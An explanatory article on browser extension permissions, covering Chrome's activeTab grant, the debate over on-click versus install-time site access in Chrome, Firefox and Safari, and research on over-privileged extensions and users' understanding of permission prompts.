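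This gave up less protection than it might seem. A script on one page of a site can already request the site's other pages as the user, so even the old grant gave access to the whole origin while the page was open. Web apps such as Gmail also tend to change their content without loading a new page, which Chrome never counted as navigation.

The change lets the extension see what the user does next. If someone clips a product page and then goes to the checkout on the same origin, the clipper still has access to the page where they type their card number. Under the old rule, it would have lost access when the checkout page loaded.

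### Frames from other sites

Many pages embed other pages in frames. Adverts, videos and payment forms often work this way. The grant covers a frame only if it has the same origin as the main page.

A bug report to Mozilla demonstrated a vulnerability in Firefox with an extension whose only permission was `activeTab`. When the user clicked its icon, the extension loaded a different website in an invisible frame on the current page, ran a script inside the frame and read that site's cookies. One click on any page could therefore give an extension access to any site that allowed other pages to embed it.

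Mozilla then compromised by letting extensions reach frames that were in the page's original HTML, but not frames that scripts had added. For Manifest V3 extensions, a test in Mozilla's code now requires Chrome's rule.

The developer who filed another report with Mozilla expected a looser rule, arguing that a user who clicks an extension's icon is agreeing to let it work with everything in the tab, including frames. This matches what the user sees, since a page usually doesn't show where a frame begins. But an extension can add its own frames, so if the click gave it access to everything in the tab, it would also get access to whatever it chose to load in those frames.

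`activeTab` doesn't give access to frames from other domains, which limits some honest extensions. Level Access, which makes a tool for testing whether websites are accessible to disabled people, gives the example of a bank's loan calculator in a frame from another domain, which the tool couldn't test with `activeTab`. Gordon (2024), in *inject Script In Cross-Domain iFrame on Action Button Click*, asked other developers how to get a script into such a frame. woxxom answered that `activeTab` excludes these frames on purpose and that the only solution was to request optional permissions for the frame's site.

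Screenshots get around this rule, as they do an administrator's block: an extension with a grant can photograph a frame that it can't read.

### What an attacker gets

According to Chrome's guide, `activeTab` limits what an attacker can do after taking over an extension. The attacker must wait for the user to invoke the extension, and then has access to one tab until it closes or navigates to another site.

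This works well against a malicious update like the one QuickLens users received. Chrome unloads the old version of an extension to install a new one, and unloading removes its grants, so the attacker starts with no access to any page. If the clipper's user saves two articles a day, the attacker sees at most two news sites on the first day, and doesn't see the user's inbox or bank account unless the user clips something there.

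How much the delay helps depends on where people use the extension. An assistant that drafts email replies gets most of its clicks on webmail, and one click there exposes the inbox. For its users, `activeTab` may delay the attack by only an hour.

The argument is stronger for an honest extension with a bug that a malicious page can exploit. When the user invokes the extension on the malicious page, the grant covers only that page's own site, which the attacker already controls. But grants in other tabs remain live, so if the user clipped a bank statement with the extension and left that tab open, the attacker could use the extension to reach the bank's site.

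Extensions that are malicious from the start can gain access more easily, because they can ask the user to click. A fake AI assistant that offers to summarise pages will get many clicks, each on a page the user cares about.

### What the grant does not limit

When a grant expires, the extension keeps whatever it has already copied, so expiry protects only what the user does later. The clipper can read a page and send its contents to a server in a second or two, and a malicious extension could steal the page just as quickly.

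The grant also doesn't separate one part of a site from another. Someone who clips a recipe from a shared document on `docs.google.com` also gives the clipper a way to reach their other documents there. The clipper can run a script on the page that requests them, and the browser attaches the user's login as it does for the page's own requests. Chrome blocks the extension from a second tab on the same site, but this protects less than it seems to, because the extension can often get the same information from the site's server.

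Within that origin, the extension can do anything it is programmed to do. The clipper's user wants it to read an article, but the same click would let it post a comment or change the account's email address. The click shows only that the user wanted to use the extension, not what for. Choosing a menu item such as "Save this picture" is more specific, but Chrome gives the extension the same access as it would for a click on the icon.

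### User-driven access control

*User-Driven Access Control* (Roesner, Kohno and colleagues, 2012) describes the general idea behind `activeTab`, which is that a system can infer permission from something the user does anyway. For example, when someone attaches a photo to a message, they choose it in the operating system's file picker, and the messaging program gets access to only that photo without a separate permission prompt.

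They wanted to replace two common ways of asking users for permission. With a manifest, users must decide at installation, before they know what the program will do with the access, and the access is then permanent. Prompts come at a better time but interrupt people who have already decided, so they learn to click "yes" without reading.

Their solution was a set of buttons, called access control gadgets, that belong to the system but sit inside an application's window. To offer photos, a chat program reserves a space on the screen, and the system draws a camera button there. When the user clicks it, the system takes the picture and hands it to the program, which never gets control of the camera. For longer tasks, such as navigation with a map, the button starts a session that the user can stop.

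Roesner and colleagues built this into a research operating system and examined the idea in several ways:

- They collected 631 publicly known vulnerabilities in Chrome and Firefox. Of the 70 that involved access to things like the user's files, clipboard or saved form entries, their design would have eliminated 36 of 44 in Chrome (82%) and 25 of 26 in Firefox (96%).
- They went through 100 popular Android apps and found 143 uses of resources such as the camera, location and contacts. In 62% of these, the app needed access only in direct response to something the user did. They concluded that just five of the apps truly needed permanent access.
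- They surveyed 186 people, most of whom thought that an app couldn't use a resource before the user pressed the relevant button, and that it shouldn't be able to. People were less strict about location than about the camera or text messages.

The vulnerability figures come from the researchers' own reading of bug reports, not from attacks on a working system. The apps date from 2011, and more than four-fifths of the people surveyed were men. None of the studies was about access to web pages. Still, the Android result is encouraging for `activeTab` because it suggests that much of the permanent access in use at the time was unnecessary. *Overhaul*, by Onarlioglu, Robertson and Kirda, later applied a similar approach to traditional desktop operating systems.

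`activeTab` is crude compared with the camera button, which delivers one photo per click. A click on the clipper's icon lets the extension read and change any page of the site in that tab until the tab leaves that site. A closer equivalent would be a "clip" button built into Chrome that gave the extension a copy of the article's text. That would be enough for the clipper, but an extension that changes pages would need a different button, and Chrome's programmers would have to design one for each kind of task.

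Even the camera button doesn't control what an application does with the photo afterwards. Roesner and colleagues left that problem out of their design, because an application that legitimately has the user's data can already send it over the network.

### Why the browser has to recognise the gesture

An extension's click handler is ordinary code that the extension can run at any time. A script in a web page can also trigger a click on any of the page's buttons without the user touching the mouse. If either counted as an invocation, `activeTab` would give an extension the same access as `<all_urls>` without the warning that `<all_urls>` triggers.

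Chrome therefore creates the grant in its own code, at the point where it receives the user's input. Another test file from Chromium (2012) runs an extension's action first without the grant, and the extension can't even read the tab's address. It then runs the same action with the grant, and the extension gets access.

*In what scenarios does executeScript + activeTab work* (Zhu, 2022) describes an extension that ran into this rule. It had `activeTab` and tried to insert a script each time the user switched tabs. Chrome refused, although the same function worked after the user clicked the extension's icon. Switching tabs is also deliberate, but the user is acting on the browser rather than the extension.

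Who draws the button also matters. Roesner and colleagues tested an older design in which an application could draw its own copy and paste buttons, and the system supplied only the text beside the mouse pointer. When the button and the text didn't match, users mostly followed the false button, and 87% of the attacks succeeded. Most participants said they hadn't noticed the text.

All four of Chrome's gestures take place in parts of the browser that web pages can't draw on, or through keys that the browser receives directly. This is stricter than the rule for `permissions.request`, which accepts a click on a button inside the extension's own window. However, the extension chooses its icon and menu wording. Chrome can verify that the user clicked and which extension they clicked on, but a misleading label can still trick them into clicking. Roesner and colleagues concede that their gadgets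 have the same weakness, and give the hypothetical example of a noughts and crosses game whose circles are really location buttons.

### Extensions that cannot wait for a click

Some extensions have to act before the user can click. An ad blocker, for example, must stop an advert before the browser fetches it. Clicking the icon and then reloading the page wouldn't help much, because the grant covers only requests to the page's own origin, and adverts usually come from other companies' servers. Chrome lets an extension supply a list of blocking rules, and simple blocking by this route needs no host permission, but hiding the empty boxes that the adverts leave behind does need one.

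Password managers that fill in login forms as pages load have a similar problem, since they must check every page for a form. A manager could wait for a click or a keyboard shortcut instead. With `activeTab`, this would work on any login page whose form isn't in a frame from another site. The extra step may also have a security benefit, since nine of the 21 Chrome vulnerabilities that Roesner and colleagues classed as leaks of user data involved automatic form filling.

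For other extensions, `activeTab` works but becomes tedious. Extension Workshop's *Requesting the right permissions*, part of Mozilla's advice to developers, recommends it for an extension that replaces colours that colour-blind users find hard to tell apart. The permission fits because the extension acts at the user's request. But colour blindness affects the user on every site, and they would have to click again each time they moved to a new one.

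Roesner and colleagues met the same limit on phones. An antivirus app that checks incoming text messages acts when a message arrives, without any user action that could count as permission. They accepted that such apps need permanent access and suggested that app stores review them more strictly. *User Interactions and Permission Use on Android* makes the compatible recommendation that background use should have its own authorisation, although apps may not need a separate dialog for resources that people use interactively.

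In a browser, that means a host permission. The price checker can list only its two shops. A password manager has to work on any site where its users have accounts, and an ad blocker that hides boxes has to work almost everywhere, so their developers usually request access to every site.

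## Which access a new extension starts with

`activeTab` limits an extension only if its developer chooses it. If the developer declares `<all_urls>` instead, the user can still restrict the extension in Chrome's site-access settings, but most of the protection then depends on users finding those settings, because the extension otherwise keeps the access it started with.

Suppose the original page clipper, the one with `<all_urls>`, has 100,000 users, and 5% of them ever change its site access. Chrome offers them the same three settings whichever one is the default. If the default is "on all sites", at least 95,000 people leave the clipper with standing access to their inboxes and bank accounts. If the default is "on click", at most 5,000 people give it standing access to any site.

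The starting setting also matters for extensions that people install and forget. Nobody clicks a forgotten extension, so with on-click access it can't read any pages, even if its developer sells it. With standing access, a buyer can read every page those users visit after releasing a single update.

The default also determines whether a cautious user has to find the setting that takes away broad access, or a developer whose extension starts with none has to ask for access and explain why it is needed.

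### What browsers grant at installation

Browsers differ in the access they give a new extension. Mozilla's *host_permissions*, a reference page for extension developers, compares what their install prompts show. The table adds what an extension can access right after an ordinary user installs it.

| Browser | Install prompt lists the sites | Access straight after installation |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome | Yes | Every declared site |
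| Firefox with Manifest V3, up to version 126 | No | None until the user grants it |
| Firefox with Manifest V3, from version 127 | Yes | Every declared site |
| Safari | No | None until the user allows it |

When a user accepts the install prompt in Chrome or current Firefox, the extension gets access to every site the prompt lists, and the user can only remove sites afterwards. Safari leaves the sites out of the prompt and asks about them later.

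### Chrome's plan to start on click

Google announced the site-access settings on October 1, 2018, in the Chromium Blog post *Trustworthy Chrome Extensions, by default*. Google said it was adding them because host permissions, which let extensions read and change websites automatically, had led to both deliberate and accidental misuse. Nearly half of Chrome's desktop users were actively using extensions by then. Despite the post's title, the settings that arrived in Chrome 70 didn't change the default, and new extensions still started with access to every site they declared.

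Google meant to restrict access further in Manifest V3. An early design document proposed `activeTab`-style access as the default and stated that extensions would be unable to request `<all_urls>`. This worried Jon Howard, whose shopping extension highlighted offers at more than 4,000 retailers. The list of retailers changed too often to write into a manifest. In *A question about &lt;all_urls&gt; host permissions in MV3*, Howard (2020) asked Google whether it would remove the pattern entirely.

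Simeon Vincent, who then worked with extension developers for Google, replied that it wasn't. Developers could still declare `<all_urls>`, but new installations would start on "when you click the extension", and users could then allow more access. In January 2021, Vincent added that the change would apply to every new installation, regardless of manifest version. People who already had an extension would keep their current settings.

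Tomislav Zorčec raised a case the plan didn't cover. Zorčec's company made an extension that tests websites by recording actions in a browser and replaying them on remote machines. The company relied on getting access to all sites automatically, and Zorčec called losing that access a blocker. Vincent said Chrome had no command-line switch to grant it and suggested filing a feature request.

Manifest V3 then arrived without the new default, which for a time left careful developers worse off. Under Manifest V2, they could list sites as optional and request them later. Google had redesigned this part of the manifest on the assumption that Chrome would soon stop granting sites at installation. As Carothers (2021) pointed out in *MV3 broad host permissions question*, developers who wanted to request sites one at a time therefore had to declare all of them, and Chrome then granted them all immediately.

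Vincent answered in August 2021 that Google had planned to release the two changes at about the same time, but the interface for the new default was taking longer than expected. Chrome's `optional_host_permissions` key now lets developers request access to sites one at a time again.

By 2023 Google was much less definite about the default. At its developer conference that May, the extensions team showed designs for an install prompt that let users choose site access. A rough sketch from 2020 had preselected on-click access, but the new designs all seemed to preselect "on all sites". Vincent (2023), who had left Google by then, noticed the difference in *Default host permission grants during installation* and asked which default Google now intended. Oliver Dunk replied that the team hadn't decided and was "very aware of the potential churn for developers".

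In November 2024, Google announced its new extensions menu and said that extensions would still get access to all the hosts they request at installation. Chrome for Developers explained that developers had often raised concerns about changing this.

### The October 2026 test

Google has since begun to test the on-click default after all. *Chrome prepara mudança séria nas permissões das extensões* (Pixel Magazine, October 6, 2026) relays an Android Police report about a new dialog in Chrome Canary, found by Leopeva64, who is known for spotting unreleased browser features. When someone installs an extension, the dialog lets them choose whether it runs when they click it or always on all sites. Chrome preselects the first option.

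Google had not announced a date for bringing it to the stable version. *Browser extension permissions* (Rijo, 2026), a trade-press guide published two weeks later, still describes access to all sites as something users grant once, at installation.

The page clipper's users would hardly notice the new default, because they already click it to save a page. An ad blocker would let adverts through on every page until the user changed the setting. Pixel Magazine expects the same problem with grammar checkers and password managers, and criticises Google for leaving users to work it out. The dialog appears only once, and people who click through it quickly may later think Chrome has a bug.

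The dialog also leaves out Chrome's middle setting, "on specific sites". Someone who wants a grammar checker only in their webmail has to choose between clicking it each time and letting it run everywhere, unless they know that Chrome has more options elsewhere in its settings.

Because the question appears at installation, it doesn't affect extensions people already have. This seriously limits its value against attacks like the one on QuickLens, since someone who buys an extension to abuse it wants its existing users. The new default would protect users only gradually, as they replaced old extensions or moved to new computers.

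A browser can be stricter than this with installed extensions. According to Mozilla's *Firefox 153 release notes for developers*, Firefox now turns off access to local files for every extension, including those already installed, until the user allows it. But far fewer extensions presumably need access to local files than to websites, so Mozilla could do this without breaking much.

### Firefox's opt-in period

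Mozilla had already tried the default that Google kept postponing. In May 2022, its *Manifest v3 in Firefox* announced that Firefox would treat all site access as optional for Manifest V3 extensions. Mozilla had seen extensions misuse their access in ways that harmed users' privacy and wanted to encourage developers to use narrow or temporary access. It hadn't yet decided how to handle privacy and security extensions that need to work on every site.

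*Treat host permissions as optional in MV3 manifest*, by the Mozilla programmer zombie, describes a change planned for Firefox 100. At installation, Firefox would stop giving Manifest V3 extensions access to the sites listed under `host_permissions` and `content_scripts`, and the install prompt would stop mentioning those sites. A preference, off by default, would apply the same rule to Manifest V2 extensions.

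Mozilla described all Manifest V3 permissions as opt-in, which confused some developers. In *Opt-in permissions for MV3 extensions*, a thread on Mozilla's forum, one developer wondered whether users would have to approve access to tabs and browsing history separately. In a test, the extension worked without any extra step, because only site access had become opt-in.

Firefox 105 then began giving an extension temporary access to a site when the user clicked the extension's toolbar button there, even if its manifest didn't include `activeTab`. This applied to sites that the extension had declared but had not yet been granted access to. Safari already did this, according to zombie's *Automatic activeTab for ungranted host permissions in MV3*, and so did Chrome when the user chose on-click access.

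Mozilla also built an extensions button for the toolbar. Durand (2022) announced in *Intent to soft-ship* that people could use it to see which extensions had access to a site, and to grant or revoke that access while using the site.

These changes let an extension like the clipper work in Firefox much as it did in Chrome. They did not help extensions that had to act as a page loaded, and their developers soon complained.

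One of them made an extension that needed two OpenAI sites, including the one for ChatGPT. Firefox's install prompt didn't mention either site, and after installation the extension did nothing. feedbro.reader, in *WebExtension MV3 manifest.json*, listed six steps that users had to take to make it work:

1. Click the puzzle-piece icon.
2. Click the cog beside the extension's name.
3. Choose "Manage Extension".
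4. Open the "Permissions" tab.
5. Switch on both sites.
6. Reload the page.

Few people would guess this, and the extension had already received several low ratings because of it.

The developer couldn't solve the problem by asking for access during installation, because Firefox, like Chrome, shows a permission request only in response to a user gesture. Rob Wu of Mozilla suggested that extensions open a tab after installation with an explanation and a button. In the discussion me+bz started, *Offer controls for MV3 host permissions during install flow*, another developer named Danny Lin objected that people could miss the tab or forget to press the button. Lin was working on a blocker for malicious sites that had to download its blacklist on installation. Without access, the blocker might not protect its users, and they might not realise it.

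In *[Blog post] Manifest V3 Updates*, a developer complained that Firefox showed an extension's request for access only as a tiny blue dot on the extensions button. The menu behind the button didn't make clear whether a click would grant access once or from then on, so even people who noticed the request could misunderstand it. The developer was keeping their extension on Manifest V2 for this reason.

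Firefox's rule also applied to extensions that companies installed on employees' computers, as administrators discussed in *Allowing accessing data on all websites for group policy installations*. Chrome does not withhold site access from such extensions.

### Firefox's return to install-time access

Mozilla first planned to keep the opt-in rule and improve the install prompt so that users could choose which sites to allow as they installed an extension. If an extension asked for only a few sites, Firefox would tick them in advance. A Mozilla programmer said the limit would probably be six to ten sites, while Mozilla's *Design changes to the install prompt to Include permission toggles* put it at fewer than six. An extension with `<all_urls>` would have needed an explicit choice from the user.

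This was a sensible compromise. The price checker, with its two shops, would have worked immediately for anyone who accepted the prompt without changing it, while the clipper would have started without standing access. But Mozilla didn't finish the design. In 2024 its programmers decided to grant host permissions at installation, "at least until a better UX exists", meaning a better interface for choosing them.

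Firefox 127 introduced the change on June 11, 2024, according to Mozilla's *Manifest V3 updates landed in Firefox 127* (2024). Mozilla had announced it a month earlier in *Manifest V3 Updates* (2024), which described the old behaviour as "a major hurdle" for Manifest V3 extensions, based on feedback from users and developers.

Mozilla restored only part of the old system. Under Manifest V2, users couldn't revoke access to sites they had accepted at installation. They can revoke a Manifest V3 extension's access at any time, so developers still have to check which sites their extensions can access. The new prompt covers only installation. According to Mozilla, if an update requests new sites, Firefox doesn't show them to the user.

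Mozilla may also have become less interested in detailed choices at installation. In *Not showing all the permissions of an add-on during installation*, a Mozilla programmer reported that people in user research understood the install prompt better when it listed fewer permissions. A separate switch for each site would probably make the prompt harder to understand. Chrome's experimental dialog, which has two choices, seems to fit this finding better.

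### Safari's per-site prompts

Safari also withholds access to sites by default, as the Mozilla programmer who answered me+bz pointed out, and Apple has kept this default. The user installs an extension without seeing a list of the sites it requests. When the extension later tries to access a page, Safari marks the extension's icon with a warning and asks the user about that site. The user can refuse, allow access temporarily or allow it permanently.

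When an extension asks for access site by site instead of at installation, the user can see the site they are deciding about. Someone who would accept "all websites" without much thought might hesitate when a coupon finder asks for access to their bank. The disadvantage is that an extension meant for every site keeps asking until the user allows all sites or stops using it.

Prompts for individual sites can also be confusing because a single page contains content from many sites. Ajay (2025) reported a bug to WebKit, the project behind Safari's browser engine. An extension had listed all sites as optional and hadn't requested any of them yet, so Safari shouldn't have prompted the user. But on a Cambridge Dictionary page, Safari showed a warning and asked for access to `gum.criteo.com`, which belongs to an advertising company. Someone looking up a word has no way to judge that request. The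 bug was still present in Safari 18.6 in September 2025.

### The argument over broken extensions

Developers and browser makers have argued about the right default for years, and the discussion that Vincent started in 2023 contains most of the arguments. Uladzimir Yankovich, the founder of the extension Manganum, argued against a restrictive default because Manganum can't work without access to all sites. Yankovich wanted to mark that access as mandatory, so that people who objected could choose not to install the extension. Otherwise, users would install a broken extension without realising it, and the developer would have to notice and teach them how to fix it.

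Yankovich also argued that people can't make an informed choice at installation, because they haven't used the extension yet. Vincent thought this was a better argument for starting extensions with access to no sites. In Vincent's view, new users should first try an extension on a couple of unimportant websites, and let it run everywhere only once they trust it.

Vincent compared site access to camera access on a phone. Apps don't get camera access by default, so an app that wants it has to ask and explain why. Vincent considered this extra work fair, since the developer is the one "trying to do something dangerous".

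Yankovich was largely persuaded. Android had moved its most dangerous permissions to requests made while people use an app. Yankovich thought this had worked because it applied to every app, large or small, so people quickly learned what to expect, and that making all host permissions optional in the same way would be fair to everyone.

However, the comparison with cameras has limits. Jackie Han pointed out that people understand what a camera permission means, whereas even developers often misunderstand host permissions. An ad blocker also has no obvious moment to ask for access, while a camera app can ask when the user presses the camera button.

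A restrictive default could also backfire if people learn to grant everything. Cuyler Stuwe recommended that developers make all permissions optional, request them on a page that opens after installation, and block the extension's features until the user agrees to the minimum it needs. An honest developer can use this page to explain each permission. But a developer can also use it to demand access to all sites, so the user still has to grant that access or go without the extension, as today. A fake AI assistant could make the same demand. After a few such pages, people might choose "always on all sites" for the clipper too, to avoid trouble.

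Nobody in these discussions had figures on how often this would happen. Vincent expected the default to have a "massive impact on grant rates" and asked whether Google would publish how many Canary users changed the setting. Dunk said it was too early to commit to any statistics.

A restrictive default is useful even if people override it for some extensions. Most people with an ad blocker will let it run on every site whatever the default is. The default helps by limiting extensions that request access to every site but can do their job after a click, and extensions that people no longer use.

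Some users would never adjust the settings themselves. In the discussion woxxom started about Chrome's new menu, a developer named Greg described installing an extension if it looks useful and trustworthy, removing it if it doesn't, and seeing "no middle ground" in controlling its sites. Someone like this will keep the starting setting unless the extension stops working.

Firefox's reversal supports Yankovich's complaint. When a browser withholds access without clearly asking the user, extensions that run on page load look broken, and users blame their developers. This happened often enough that Mozilla stopped withholding access by default, after trying to make that default easier to use.

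Firefox's experience is much weaker evidence against the dialog that Google is testing. Firefox did not show anything about site access during installation, so people had no reason to expect that an extension would need anything more from them. Chrome's dialog prompts them about site access at the start, although it may still confuse people who click through it.

Firefox extension developers could also keep getting site access at installation by staying on Manifest V2, which Mozilla had no plans to drop. Moving to Manifest V3 could therefore make an extension look worse than its competitors. Many developers were also bringing over extensions written for Chrome, where they could usually count on having access. If Google applied a new default to all new installations, as Vincent described in 2021, developers couldn't avoid it by keeping an old manifest version, and they would have a much stronger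 reason to handle missing access well.

The reversal also doesn't show that the opt-in rule failed to protect anyone. Mozilla based its decision on feedback, and its announcement gives no figures for how many people granted access or how much harm the rule prevented. Feedback probably understates that benefit, because people whose extensions stopped working complained to Mozilla or left bad reviews, while someone whose malicious extension never got access to their inbox would have had no reason to write in.

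## How much access extensions hold and how people use the controls

An on-click default would matter most for extensions that request access to every site, which about a third do. For *Towards Browser Controls to Protect Cookies from Malicious Extensions*, Tyler and De Oliveira Nunes (2024) crawled the Chrome and Firefox stores in March 2024 and analysed the manifests of 119,152 Chrome extensions and 37,631 Firefox extensions. They report broad host patterns in 35.2% of them, although their counts add up to 35.4%. The share was almost the same in both stores.

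### What the store-wide counts measure

Tyler and De Oliveira Nunes searched the text of each manifest for `<all_urls>` and for three other patterns that cover all encrypted sites, all unencrypted sites or both. Nearly all the extensions they counted had patterns for every site. Another 1% of extensions had a pattern for all encrypted sites only.

A text search is easy to repeat, but it counts every match the same way, whatever the pattern is for. `<all_urls>` listed under `host_permissions` gives access from installation, while under `optional_host_permissions` it gives access only after the user agrees. Under `web_accessible_resources`, it only determines which websites may load files from the extension. Counting all three somewhat overstates how many extensions can read every page from the start. The search also misses extensions that list a great many sites one by one, as Jon Howard's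 shopping extension would have had to do for its 4,000 retailers.

The count gives an extension with ten users the same weight as one with ten million, and most extensions have few users. *I have no idea how to make it safer* (Agarwal, Mrowczynski and colleagues) found that only about 1% of published extensions have more than 10,000 users. Popular extensions seem to request more access. Of the 50 most downloaded Firefox extensions, 47 requested access to data on all websites, according to *Understanding Users’ Knowledge about the Privacy and Security of Browser Extensions* (Kariryaa, Savino and colleagues, 2021).

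Most people with several extensions therefore probably have at least one that can read every page. Even at the store-wide rate of 35%, someone who picked eight extensions at random would have a 97% chance of getting at least one with a broad pattern.

To test what an attacker could do with this access, Tyler and De Oliveira Nunes built a cookie manager that secretly sent the browser's cookies to their own server. Websites use cookies to remember who is logged in. With the stolen cookies, they opened their test accounts at Google, Amazon and Facebook in a different browser without entering a password. About 5% of the extensions in their crawl had permission to use the cookie API, and 54.8% of those also had a pattern that matched every site.

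Other counts are hard to compare with this one. *Passwords and FIDO2 Are Meant To Be Secret* examined 101,414 Chrome extensions collected in August and September 2022 and found that 12,576, about 12%, could insert scripts into any page. It counted what extensions could do with their permissions rather than searching for patterns anywhere in the manifest, so the difference doesn't show that broad access nearly tripled by 2024. Seetharam and colleagues cite a 2025 analysis, reported by the news site Dark Reading, in which 51% of more than 300,000 extensions requested "overly permissive" access. That figure depends on what the analysts considered excessive, which could include API permissions as well as sites.

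None of these figures gives the share of extensions that declare `activeTab`. Tyler and De Oliveira Nunes didn't search for it, but they published the manifests they collected, so someone else could count the extensions that declare it. That count alone wouldn't show how many developers had replaced `<all_urls>` with `activeTab`, since an extension can declare both.

They also didn't compare broad access under Manifest V2 and Manifest V3, although Chrome extensions were split almost evenly between the two at the time. Pantelaios and Kapravelos (2024), in *Manifest V3 Unveiled*, compared the formats, but by the functions they offer extensions. They automatically converted 517 known malicious extensions from Manifest V2 to V3 and ran them in Chromium, where only 154 (29.8%) still worked. After they added a declaration that let the extensions bring in outside code, 290 (56%) worked.

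The converter couldn't handle every extension, so it may have caused some of the failures. The result is still some evidence that Manifest V3 makes existing attacks harder to run, but not that developers request access to fewer sites, because Manifest V3 still accepts `<all_urls>`.

### Permissions that extensions request but don't use

Some extensions may need broad permissions, so researchers have also tried to measure over-privilege, meaning permissions an extension doesn't need. They can't easily tell what an extension needs, but they can check whether its code ever uses the permissions its manifest requests.

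Picazo-Sanchez, Ortiz-Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Are chrome extensions compliant with the spirit of least privilege?*, did this for 136,018 browser extensions that they downloaded in December 2019. They used static analysis, which examines code without running it:

1. They built test extensions with different permissions to learn which browser functions each permission makes available.
2. They listed the API permissions in each extension's manifest, both required and optional.
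3. They searched the extension's code for calls to those functions. To do so, they converted the code into a tree of its parts, which let them recognise a call even if the developer had given the function another name.
4. They marked the extension as potentially over-privileged if at least one permission had no matching call.

By this test, 80,470 extensions (59.2%) were potentially over-privileged. Of the 18,991 that requested the cookie permission, 12,174 didn't appear to use it. Of the 15,602 that requested `webRequest`, which lets an extension observe network traffic, 10,667 didn't appear to use it.

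The method can overstate the problem when an extension uses a permission but hides the call, for instance by scrambling its code or generating new code as it runs. Up to 24% of the extensions had a setting that could allow them to generate code this way. The method can also understate the problem, because it counts a permission as used if a single line of code matches, even if that line never runs. The researchers checked 662 randomly chosen extensions by hand, but they read the same files, so they could also have missed calls that an extension assembles as it runs.

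Unused permissions may often be honest mistakes. Picazo-Sanchez and colleagues suspect that the `tabs` permission confuses developers. An extension needs it only to read a few details of a tab, such as its address and title, but a developer could easily assume that the more than 80 other functions and events for working with tabs also require it.

An older study, Rana and Nagda's *A Security Analysis Of Browser Extensions* (2014), similarly found that almost half of 9,558 popular Chrome extensions requested more permissions than they used. About 70% of those had just one unnecessary permission. Rana and Nagda looked for calls only in background scripts, but an extension can also use its permissions from a popup or settings page, so some of the permissions they counted as unused were probably in use.

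Neither study measured excessive access to sites. Picazo-Sanchez and colleagues automatically passed any extension whose only permissions were site patterns, even if one of them was `<all_urls>`. The original page clipper should pass too, despite its unnecessary access to sites, because it uses both of its API permissions.

This kind of excess is much harder to find in code. An extension that uses the cookie API has to call it by name, but a script that collects an article's text can look the same whether it needs to run on one newspaper's site or on all of them. A researcher would have to know what the extension is for, and then judge whether it could wait for the user to click before getting access to a page.

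### AI-powered extensions

Google has published figures on how many extensions use AI, but not on the permissions they request. According to Mihajlija, 17% of the extensions created for the Chrome Web Store in the year before May 2026 use AI. Seetharam and colleagues searched 5,551 AI-themed extensions for malware but didn't report what share of them requested access to every site.

Permissions alone would be a poor guide to which of these extensions are dangerous. Seetharam and colleagues classed one of them, Supersonic AI, as malicious. It had 26 users and offered to summarise emails and draft replies in Gmail and Outlook. When a user asked for a reply, it sent the whole email thread to its developer's server. To produce summaries, it also sent emails that the user had only opened, including one with a LinkedIn verification code. An honest assistant might need the same access to the inbox,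 and if its model ran on a server, it would also have to send emails there.

On-click access would have protected Supersonic AI's users only until they first clicked the extension in their webmail. They would have been better off if it had received only the email they wanted to answer.

### The pressure on developers

The Chrome Web Store tells developers to request the narrowest permissions their extension needs, and Google reviews extensions before publishing them. To learn how developers think about security, Agarwal and colleagues interviewed 21 developers between July and November 2024 and gave them two programming tasks for an imaginary online shop. The researchers had planted unnecessary API permissions in the manifests and set the content scripts to run on every site. They then asked participants to make any changes they wanted before publishing.

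Of the 17 developers who attempted the tasks, eight noticed at least one unnecessary API permission, and only six suggested changing the site access. One developer who missed the planted permissions had said they always used the minimum possible set. These shares may not hold for developers in general, because the group was small and people may check a stranger's practice code less carefully than their own extension before publishing it.

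Review seems to give developers a reason to request fewer permissions. One participant was careful with permissions because requesting them could make review longer and harder, but still missed the planted permissions. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that developers may limit API permissions mainly to avoid delays, and that they showed much less concern about host permissions.

Review can also encourage bad practices. Another participant updated their extension only once a year to avoid repeated reviews. They kept most of its logic on a website and loaded the code from there as the extension ran. This breaks the store's rules and means much of the code that users run never goes through Google's review.

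Companies also offer developers money for the access that their extensions already have. Five participants said that companies emailed them every week, offering $50 to $100 per 1,000 users to add outside scripts to their extensions. A clipper with 100,000 users would earn $5,000 to $10,000 at that rate. One developer said such companies would buy an extension outright for $10,000. A developer who earns nothing from an extension might find these offers tempting, and an extension that can read every site is presumably worth more to the buyer.

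It is unclear how well the review catches bad extensions. *Did I Vet You Before?* (2024) found that 86% of the rule-breaking extensions in its sample were extremely similar to ones Google had already vetted, and that these near-copies stayed in the store for months or even years. Most replaced the page people see when they open a new tab, so the result may not apply to AI assistants or page clippers. But if Google often misses near-copies of extensions it has already examined, it probably also misses needlessly broad permissions, which are harder to judge.

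Google tightened its data rules for extensions on August 1, 2026. CyberInsider (2026) reports that developers may now collect only data strictly necessary for an extension's stated purpose. They must prominently disclose all data collection, even when it is an obvious part of what the extension does, and tell users if their practices change. Google can remove extensions that don't comply.

These rules limit what developers may do with data, but not which sites Chrome lets an extension read. The clipper could keep `<all_urls>` and still comply by collecting only the articles its user saves. CyberInsider described the policy before it took effect, so its report can't show whether developers have since collected less data or requested access to fewer sites.

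### What people understand about permissions

If developers ask for too much access, users have to recognise it. Kariryaa and colleagues surveyed 353 people who used extensions, with an average age of 28 and more computer science experience than the general public. Of these, 85% used an ad blocker. When the researchers asked whether an ad blocker could read their passwords on websites, only 41 people correctly said yes, while 142 said no and the rest didn't know.

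People did better when the question resembled something they expected extensions to do. For example, 69% knew that an extension could replace the adverts on a page, and 54% knew that one could read usernames and passwords and store them on a server. Kariryaa and colleagues suggest that people know this from using password managers and don't realise that an ad blocker has similar access.

The researchers then tested whether browsers' install prompts helped. They asked about five things an extension could do with its permissions, such as replacing shopping links or changing a social media password. Participants gained a point for each correct answer and lost one for each wrong answer, so scores ran from −5 to 5. They then saw a prompt from Chrome, Firefox or Safari, chosen at random, and answered again.

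| When people answered | Wording about websites | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Before any prompt | None | 1.69 |
| After Chrome's prompt | "Read and change all your data on the websites you visit" | 2.60 |
| After Firefox's prompt | "Access your data for all web sites" | 2.16 |
| After Safari's prompt | Can read sensitive information, with examples such as passwords and credit cards | 1.29 |

Chrome's prompt helped most, but the effect was small. Across all three browsers, 30% of people still scored zero or less after seeing a prompt. Safari's examples helped people recognise that an extension could read passwords, but seem to have led them to think it could do little else. Apple has since moved Safari to a different extension system, so this result is more useful for deciding how to word prompts than for judging the current browser.

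Even the improvement may not reflect better understanding. All five things were possible, so anyone who became more suspicious and answered "yes" to everything would have got full marks. The test couldn't measure whether people recognise what an extension with narrow permissions cannot do, which they would need to know to appreciate `activeTab`.

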